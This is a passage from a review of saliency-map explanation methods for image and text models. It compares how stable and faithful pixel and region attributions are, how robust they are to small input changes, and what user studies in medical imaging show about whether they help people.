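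Integrated gradients was generally the most stable of four methods, but the overlap stayed below 50 per cent on most tasks. Summing its scores over 20-millisecond frames or averaging them over words didn't change the overall pattern, although Shen and colleagues had expected averaging to smooth out small variations.

For spoken commands, agreement did rise when they used LIME and a simpler removal method to alter whole words and measure the effect. A command often depends on a particular word, whereas clues to a speaker's identity are spread over the whole recording. Ordinary integrated gradients has no similar option, because treating a word as one feature gives exactly the sum of its parts' scores.

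The speech and image results are compatible, because a measure of distance or visual similarity can improve while the top-ranked items still differ, as in the example with two segments. So the proof by Gong and colleagues doesn't guarantee that the most important region will stay the same after retraining.

Some disagreement between maps also reflects real differences between the networks. One network may recognise a dog by its ears and another by its snout, in which case faithful maps should differ. If one segment covers the whole head, averaging over it makes the maps agree and hides this difference. Gong and colleagues accept that stability matters less for debugging a particular network. They have in mind researchers who use networks to study the world, for example to find out which part of the retina shows signs of anaemia.

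### XRAI on medical images

The most detailed evidence on XRAI comes from chest X-rays. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared eight methods, including XRAI, on networks that detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or pneumonia. The study measured repeatability by comparing maps from two separately trained copies of InceptionV3, and reproducibility by comparing maps from InceptionV3 with maps from DenseNet121, which has a different design.

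XRAI had the best repeatability and reproducibility on both sets of X-rays. Integrated gradients, with only 25 steps, had similarities below 0.5 in all four comparisons. On pneumonia, XRAI's repeatability (0.836) was higher than RetinaNet's (0.802), although RetinaNet was trained to draw boxes around the disease.

However, two further comparisons in the supplement make these figures much less impressive. All the numbers in the table are SSIM scores for XRAI maps.

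| Maps compared | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Same X-ray, two trained copies of InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| Same X-ray, trained InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | 0.487 | 0.754 |
| Same X-ray, trained InceptionV3 and one with random weights | 0.814 | 0.723 |
| Different X-rays, one trained InceptionV3 | 0.631 | 0.646 |

For pneumothorax, two trained networks' maps of the same X-ray were hardly more alike than one network's maps of two different X-rays. Maps from a trained network and an untrained one with random weights were much more alike than those from two trained networks. High similarity between XRAI maps is therefore poor evidence that the networks learned the same thing. The pneumonia results are better, since the trained networks' maps were more alike than those in either comparison at the bottom of the table.

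Arun and colleagues suggest that combining small regions into larger ones reduces the effect of differences between networks. SSIM probably contributes as well, because it is usually calculated over small windows. In a window where both maps are flat, their contrast and structure match automatically, whatever the scores are, and large regions contain many such windows. The effect should be weaker for the much smaller segments of Gong and colleagues, but they did not measure it with a control that shuffles the scores among the segments.

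In an earlier study of pneumonia, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), much the same team used rank correlation instead of SSIM, and a different method, Grad-CAM, produced the most similar maps across network designs. XRAI's overlap with the diseased area also changed little when the team randomised the network's weights or retrained the network on randomly flipped labels.

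Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*, repeated the tests with X-rays of arms and hands. XRAI located abnormalities best and passed the repeatability and reproducibility tests, but again failed the test with random weights. Integrated gradients passed all three, although it had failed all three on the chest X-rays. So XRAI, which had been more stable on chest X-rays, passed fewer of these tests than integrated gradients here.

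### What grouping does to faithfulness

A constant map is stable, so gains in stability mean little without a test of faithfulness. Gong and colleagues tested faithfulness on 200 ImageNet photographs using deletion, insertion and μFidelity. μFidelity hides random parts of the image and correlates the fall in the predicted probability with the average score of the hidden pixels. The table gives their results for integrated gradients, in per cent.

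| Scores averaged within | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups, single pixels | 11.3 | 60.5 | 30.8 |
| Superpixels | 13.4 | 64.4 | 31.7 |
| Square patches | 18.5 | 61.8 | 30.4 |
| Random groups of pixels | 21.2 | 49.3 | 4.6 |

Averaging attributions over superpixels made deletion scores worse and insertion scores better, and hardly changed μFidelity. Deletion probably suffers because averaging gives a decisive pixel the same rank as its unimportant neighbours, so deletion removes them together. Insertion may improve because a network recognises whole patches sooner than scattered pixels.

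The other two rows are controls, with the same number of groups as the superpixel row. Random groups contain pixels from all over the image, so they test the effect of averaging over meaningless groups. The proof of stability also applies to them, but all three faithfulness scores got much worse. The drop in μFidelity to 4.6 is unusual, though, since random groups still scored 24 to 31 for the three other gradient methods in the study.

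Square patches control for compactness because they keep neighbouring pixels together but ignore the picture's outlines. Superpixels beat them on all three tests, so following the outlines seems to help. But square patches also beat single pixels on insertion by 1.3 points, a third of the superpixels' gain, so part of the improvement may come from restoring compact blocks.

Neither control assigns random scores to the actual superpixels. Hartley and colleagues did this for SWAG. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of the insertion score comes from the shape of the segments. The fill value can also change deletion and insertion scores.

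Across the four gradient methods and three tests, superpixels scored better than pixels in six comparisons, worse in five and the same in one. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so they are best read as showing that small superpixels are about as faithful as pixels on average. For integrated gradients, the 19 per cent rise in the deletion score is still a drawback for someone who needs to know which pixels matter.

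*ConEx* (2026) is more favourable to coarse explanations. Its maps give attributions for whole concepts instead of pixels, and they had better insertion and deletion scores than every other method compared, on several data sets and networks. But the method also changes how attributions are calculated, so the gain can't be credited to grouping alone.

### Segment size and the choice of segments

Gong and colleagues varied the size of their superpixels and plotted similarity between networks against μFidelity. Small superpixels increased similarity greatly and reduced faithfulness only slightly, while very large ones made both worse. About 1,000 to 2,000 segments worked well, or only 25 to 50 pixels per segment in a 224 × 224 photograph. The result therefore supports averaging over tiny patches, but is much weaker evidence about regions the size of a bird or a lung.

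The worse similarity for large segments is consistent with the proof. If each large segment is made up of whole smaller ones, averaging again can only reduce the distance further. But SSIM also takes contrast into account, so it can fall if averaging removes more of the pattern that the maps share than of their disagreement.

Size had an even larger effect on LIME. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. The paper calculated the rank correlation between repeated LIME runs on the same page, with the same segments but different random samples.

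| Segments | Correlation between runs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and one background segment | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 4 × 4 grid for the background | 0.843 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
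| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid for the background | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The 4 × 4 grid was the most stable, but text boxes did better on both tests of faithfulness. Adding the background as a single segment hardly affected stability but made both faithfulness scores much worse. Stability alone would therefore be a poor basis for choosing segments here. The text boxes also helped reveal that the network relied on identification codes printed on the pages, a reliance that superpixels often obscured.

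Much of the difference in stability probably comes from the number of segments. LIME estimates 16 scores for a 4 × 4 grid and more than 300 for the finest grid with text boxes, so with the same number of samples, each score is noisier on the finer grid. What replaces the hidden segments can also change which segment LIME ranks highest. For one photograph of a sticking plaster, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) found in *Inpainting Insights* that LIME ranked the plaster first when an image generator filled the hidden segments, but not with any of the eight ways they tried of choosing a replacement colour.

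Ordinary integrated gradients draws no random samples once the baseline is fixed, so it doesn't have this source of instability. But its explanations can also change with the segmentation, which these tests don't measure because they compare runs that use the same segments.

Region scores may not be more stable than pixel scores, because they depend on how the pixels are grouped. Suppose three pixels have scores of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two form a segment, averaging within segments gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the last two form a segment, it gives 1, 0 and 0. The second pixel looks as important as the first in one map and irrelevant in the other, although the pixel scores are the same.

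Gong and colleagues found that different superpixel algorithms changed their maps only slightly, but they judged this by eye, using plain gradient maps. Borders can't move very far when segments are 25 to 50 pixels, so maps with larger segments could differ more.

Averaging over many images reduces the problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) ranks the regions of each image by average attribution and takes each region's median rank over a test set. It compares these rankings to see whether a diagnostic network relies on the same regions as a network trained to predict the patient's sex. On chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces, the correlations between rankings were stable across random seeds and ways of dividing the images. This supports using regions to audit a network over a whole data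 set, but the explanation of one patient's scan could still change a great deal.

### Small changes to the input

Integrated gradients can change a lot when the input barely changes. For max(x₁, x₂), moving from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) shifts all the credit from the first pixel to the second. Summing the scores by segment removes this instability only if both pixels are in the same segment, whose total is 1 for both inputs. Otherwise, all the credit still moves from one segment to the other.

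The inequality behind the proof holds for any two maps that share the same segments, so it applies here too, and a fixed grid can't increase the distance between two maps. Superpixels can, because the algorithm computes them from the image, and a small change to the image may move their borders. In the three-pixel example, moving one border increases the distance between the maps from 0 to 0.71. Gong and colleagues leave changes to the input for future work.

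Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a way to guarantee that a pixel stays important or unimportant under small changes. For each image, the program does the following:

1. Add random noise to the image to make 100 copies, and compute an attribution map for each.
2. In each map, mark a chosen share of the pixels with the highest scores as important and the rest as unimportant.
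3. Certify a pixel if statistical tests show that it would get the same label in more than 75 per cent of noisy copies.

The label that a certified pixel gets most often under this noise is then safe from any change to the image smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the strength of the noise, τ is the required share of copies, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. This is the total size of the change, measured in the same way as the distance between maps. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, it alters each value by less than 0.0003.

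On ResNet-18, integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels, while RISE had the most. This shows that the pixel rankings from integrated gradients change substantially under noise that leaves the rankings of other methods largely intact. It doesn't prove that a change of 0.0003 per value would have the same effect, because the noise used for the guarantee is about 500 times stronger.

Anani and colleagues found that every method became more robust when they computed coarser attribution maps at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged them to the size of the image. On ResNet-18, however, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced almost constant grid patterns. These maps had very high certification rates but located objects no better than chance, much like the useless constant map that the theory allows.

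These results suggest that coarse attributions resist noise better, but they don't test averaging within segments. The maps from the last layer differ from pixel maps in what they score as well as in resolution. A direct test would certify integrated gradients before and after averaging within segments, once with fixed segments and once with segments recalculated for every noisy copy.

Averaging over methods is a different way to gain robustness. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, combined the maps of several methods and found the result much harder to manipulate through small changes to the image than any single method's map. They suspect this is because an attack designed for one method works poorly on others, which doesn't apply to averaging one method's scores over neighbouring pixels.

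### Whether grouping makes the baseline matter less

None of these studies computes maps from several baselines and checks whether segment scores agree better than pixel scores. With fixed segments, averaging can't increase the distance between two such maps, but it may hardly reduce it. Consider a segment of two black pixels in a linear model with weights 3 and 1:

| Baseline | First pixel | Second pixel | Average |
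|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White | −3 | −1 | −2 |

Averaging reduces the distance between the two maps only from 3.16 to 2.83. The segment's score is still 0 with a black baseline and clearly negative with a white one. If the weights were 3 and −3 instead, the average would be 0 with both baselines. The maps would then agree, but neither would show that both pixels affect the output.

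Superpixels are particularly prone to this problem because they group pixels of similar colour, so a baseline that hides a colour can hide whole segments. Because XRAI combines black and white baselines to reduce this risk, its maps can't show how stable region scores are when the baseline changes.

Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by computing integrated gradients from black, white, blurred and training-image baselines, then comparing how much the pixel and segment rankings change between baselines. Repeating the comparison with random groups of pixels would show how much of any gain in stability comes from averaging alone. A deletion test with several fill values would show whether the maps had become more alike only by losing information.

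## Whether people understand regions better than pixels or tokens

Kapishnikov and colleagues designed XRAI partly because they expected people to read regions more easily than scattered pixels. Researchers can test with human participants which map people prefer, whether a map helps them predict the network's output or notice its errors, and whether it improves their own decisions. A map can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, most people would probably like a map that always outlined the main object, but it would look the same whether the network was right or wrong, so it couldn't help anyone catch a mistake.

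Saliency maps have a mixed record in user studies. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies on images, 47 of which compared saliency maps with no explanation. In at least one condition, about 55 per cent of these 47 studies found a benefit, 30 per cent found harm and 70 per cent found no effect (a study can count more than once). We can learn little about regions from most studies because they change both the attribution method and the level of detail.

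### Which map people prefer

Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, asked 54 people in the medical field to compare two explanations of a network that looks for polyps (growths in the bowel). One was a Grad-CAM map, and the other used SHAP to estimate Shapley values for superpixels. After ten cases, 30 participants said only Grad-CAM would be useful in practice, 3 chose only SHAP and 14 wanted both.

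This result is weak evidence against superpixels, because the two maps differed in almost everything. Grad-CAM showed smooth patches of colour from red to blue, while SHAP used one colour for evidence in favour of the prediction and another for evidence against it. Some participants disliked the number of boxes, and others disliked the colours. One misunderstood what the colours meant and suggested red for disease and green for healthy. Neither map scored single pixels, so the study can't show whether doctors prefer regions to pixels.

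The reasons people gave are more informative than the vote. Several liked Grad-CAM because its red area usually covered the polyp. Hicks and colleagues warn against judging the map this way, because it is supposed to explain the prediction, not locate the polyp.

### Recognising a picture from one region

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023), participants saw only the most important 5 per cent of a photograph and decided whether it matched a label. The visible part was selected using XRAI, Grad-CAM, or the eye movements or drawings of an earlier group of people. The table gives the error rates of 24 participants in the harder of two experiments, where a wrong label always named a similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent.

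| Photographs | XRAI | Grad-CAM | Eye movements | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses and windmills | 7.5% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Offices and dining rooms | 16.2% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Deserts and wheat fields | 19.4% | 15.0% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

XRAI did well when a single object defined the class. Indoors, it tended to pick one area with clear edges, such as the seat of a chair or a dark computer screen, and that area was hard to recognise without its surroundings. Grad-CAM often included more context, such as the dishes on a dining table. The two methods did not differ statistically significantly on landscapes. Ratings by 32 participants followed the same pattern. On a ten-point scale, XRAI scored 8.6 for objects and 4.5 for indoor scenes, compared with 6.7 and 7.2 for Grad-CAM.

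Both methods produce connected regions, so this comparison is between two kinds of region. Müller and colleagues also describe a study by Lu and colleagues that comes closer to the question. People classified images more accurately from connected attributions than from more pixelated ones, but again the maps came from different methods. The human results also disagreed with automated tests of faithfulness, which isn't surprising because people do better at this task when they can recognise what a region shows. A patch showing a cat's face would help them classify the image even if the network had relied on the carpet.

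### Predicting the network and finding its errors

A map that explains a network should help people predict what the network will do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants predicted a classifier's output correctly 60.7 per cent of the time with saliency maps and 55.1 per cent without them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The experiment didn't compare different levels of detail.

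One comparison favours a coarser map. Müller reports that Achtibat and colleagues asked people whether a network had relied on an artefact in its data. Grad-CAM's coarser maps helped them, while people who saw integrated gradients did no better than chance. But Grad-CAM also calculates its scores differently, so this doesn't show that grouping the integrated gradients scores would have helped.

How much maps help also depends on the kind of error. Müller found that they often helped people notice when a network relied on the wrong part of a picture, but didn't help people understand why a network confused two similar species of fox. This was presumably because the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers. Larger regions could make this worse by hiding small differences between the maps.

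Showing several combinations of regions may help more than changing the size of the regions in one map. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) tested a graph that shows how the network's confidence changes as different patches of the image remain visible. Participants saw this graph, a Grad-CAM map or a map from another method, I-GOS, and then predicted the network's response to new sets of patches. Müller reports that the graph led to more accurate predictions. The graph can show that either a dog's ears or its snout alone would be enough for the network to recognize the dog, which a single map can't show at any level of detail.

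### Whether people make better decisions

The best-known clinical test of integrated gradients concerns diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 retina images without help, with a network's predicted grades, or with those grades and a heatmap. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with at least moderate disease that the doctors identified, and specificity is the share of other patients they correctly cleared.

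| Help | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the predicted grades. The heatmap added 1.2 points of sensitivity, which is well within the margin of error. With both grades and a heatmap, doctors graded patients with the disease more accurately but patients without it less accurately, perhaps because highlighted areas in a healthy eye made them suspect disease.

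An earlier abstract of the study, by Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), has slightly different numbers of doctors and images and reports more favourable results. For patients with the disease, accuracy was 47.5 per cent without help, 56.9 per cent with grades and 61.5 per cent with grades and a heatmap. The heatmap helped most when the network was uncertain, when the image was poor, or when there were signs that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. The study tests the effect of adding a heatmap, but neither account compares pixel maps with region maps, so it doesn't show whether grouping pixels helps.

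A study of bone fractures by Famiglini and colleagues, as reported by Müller, comes closest to changing only the level of detail. Radiologists saw either fine heatmaps or coarse ones that covered broad areas. The more experienced radiologists diagnosed fractures more accurately with the fine maps. For less experienced radiologists, the colours mattered but the level of detail did not. This is only one study, and it did not test superpixels, but it does not support the idea that coarser is better.

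### Region maps in clinical settings

Some medical projects already use region maps. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (Lee, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention trained to find signs of tuberculosis in the chest X-rays of people applying to enter the United States. The researchers applied XRAI and Grad-CAM to a small selection of X-rays, and the two methods generally highlighted similar regions. They call this step exploratory because they had no expert outlines to compare the maps with, and they did not test whether the maps helped anyone read an X-ray. They want to use the networks to check the quality of readings across batches of X-rays, and do not currently intend them for decisions about individual applicants.

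The examples include five X-rays that the network wrongly flagged as abnormal, and these have highlighted regions too. The XRAI maps shown keep regions scoring above the 70th percentile. A percentile cut-off normally highlights something in every image, so a highlighted region alone is not a sign of disease.

Since July 2020, a hospital in Navarre, Spain, has routinely used a tool that circles clusters of pixels with high integrated gradients scores when it recommends sending a patient to an ophthalmologist for suspected retinopathy. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) compared 19,828 patients screened before the tool was introduced with 22,962 screened afterwards. Three of the four general practitioners who read the images became more likely to detect the disease.

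The tool also gave the doctors a recommendation, a sorted worklist and enhanced images, so nobody can tell how much the circles contributed. Individual doctors agreed with between 23.4 and 86.6 per cent of the tool's referrals. An ophthalmologist who reviewed a sample of the rejected referrals judged that 93 per cent of those patients should have been referred.

### When a plausible region misleads

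The main danger of region maps is that a region can look right when the network used only part of it, or something else. For example, a network might recognise a bird partly from a photographer's mark in the corner, while the segmentation puts that mark in the same segment as the sky.

| Area | Pixels | Total score | Score per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.0002 |
| Sky, including the mark | 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.00006 |
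| The mark alone | 50 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

The pixels in the mark have 30 times the bird's average score, but the bird ranks first by a wide margin in the region map because the mark is averaged with the rest of the sky. XRAI tries segments of several sizes, so it would rank the mark first if one segment separated it from the sky. Otherwise, the map would show a neatly outlined bird. Even a map that ranked the sky first would not single out the mark.

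The outline can also mislead when the bird does matter. If all of its 0.40 attribution comes from 200 pixels along the edge, the region map still colours the whole bird evenly. Gong and colleagues state that their method assumes all the pixels in a superpixel have the same effect on the prediction. A reader can't tell from the map when that assumption is wrong.

People may be especially unlikely to question such a map. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people interpret a saliency map by comparing it with the areas they would have marked themselves. To test this, participants predicted which of two classes a network would choose for each of 89 images, with or without a map. Other people outlined the areas they thought important for each class, and the study used the average outlines to estimate what participants expected to see. If the theory is right, a region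 that fits the bird closely will look like good evidence for "bird" whatever the network used. Müller also cites work by Maehigashi and colleagues in which well-placed maps made people agree with a network whether or not it was correct.

Defenders of regions can reply that pixel maps mislead people too, as with the handwritten digits whose outlines look more convincing than the corner patch the network used. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested this with networks trained on captioned pictures. Fifty online workers looked at maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Both networks relied much more on the pictures, but the workers thought the caption mattered more for one of the two. They were about as likely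 to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

This reply is somewhat persuasive. Anyone comparing a picture with its caption on a pixel map has to add up hundreds of specks by eye, and a few bright ones can easily dominate the estimate. A program could add up the scores in each area by a stated rule if it separated the caption from the picture. But nobody in that experiment saw region scores, so although the result shows a weakness of pixel maps, it doesn't show that regions would have done better.

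The evidence therefore supports only the claim that connected regions can make it easier to recognise what a map highlights, mainly when one object defines the class. It doesn't show that people who see regions understand the network better or make better decisions. A fair test would show people the same integrated gradients scores, in the same colours, either by pixel or by region. It would include networks that rely on a planted mark, and participants would predict what those networks do when the mark is removed.

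Müller left out studies of text, so the review can't show whether phrases are easier to use than tokens. In the steak tartare example, phrases gave the user a clearer answer than whole sentences did, but this is one illustration, not a controlled comparison. A plausible region can mislead in text too, since a highlighted sentence may read like a sensible reason even if the model reacted to a single word in it.
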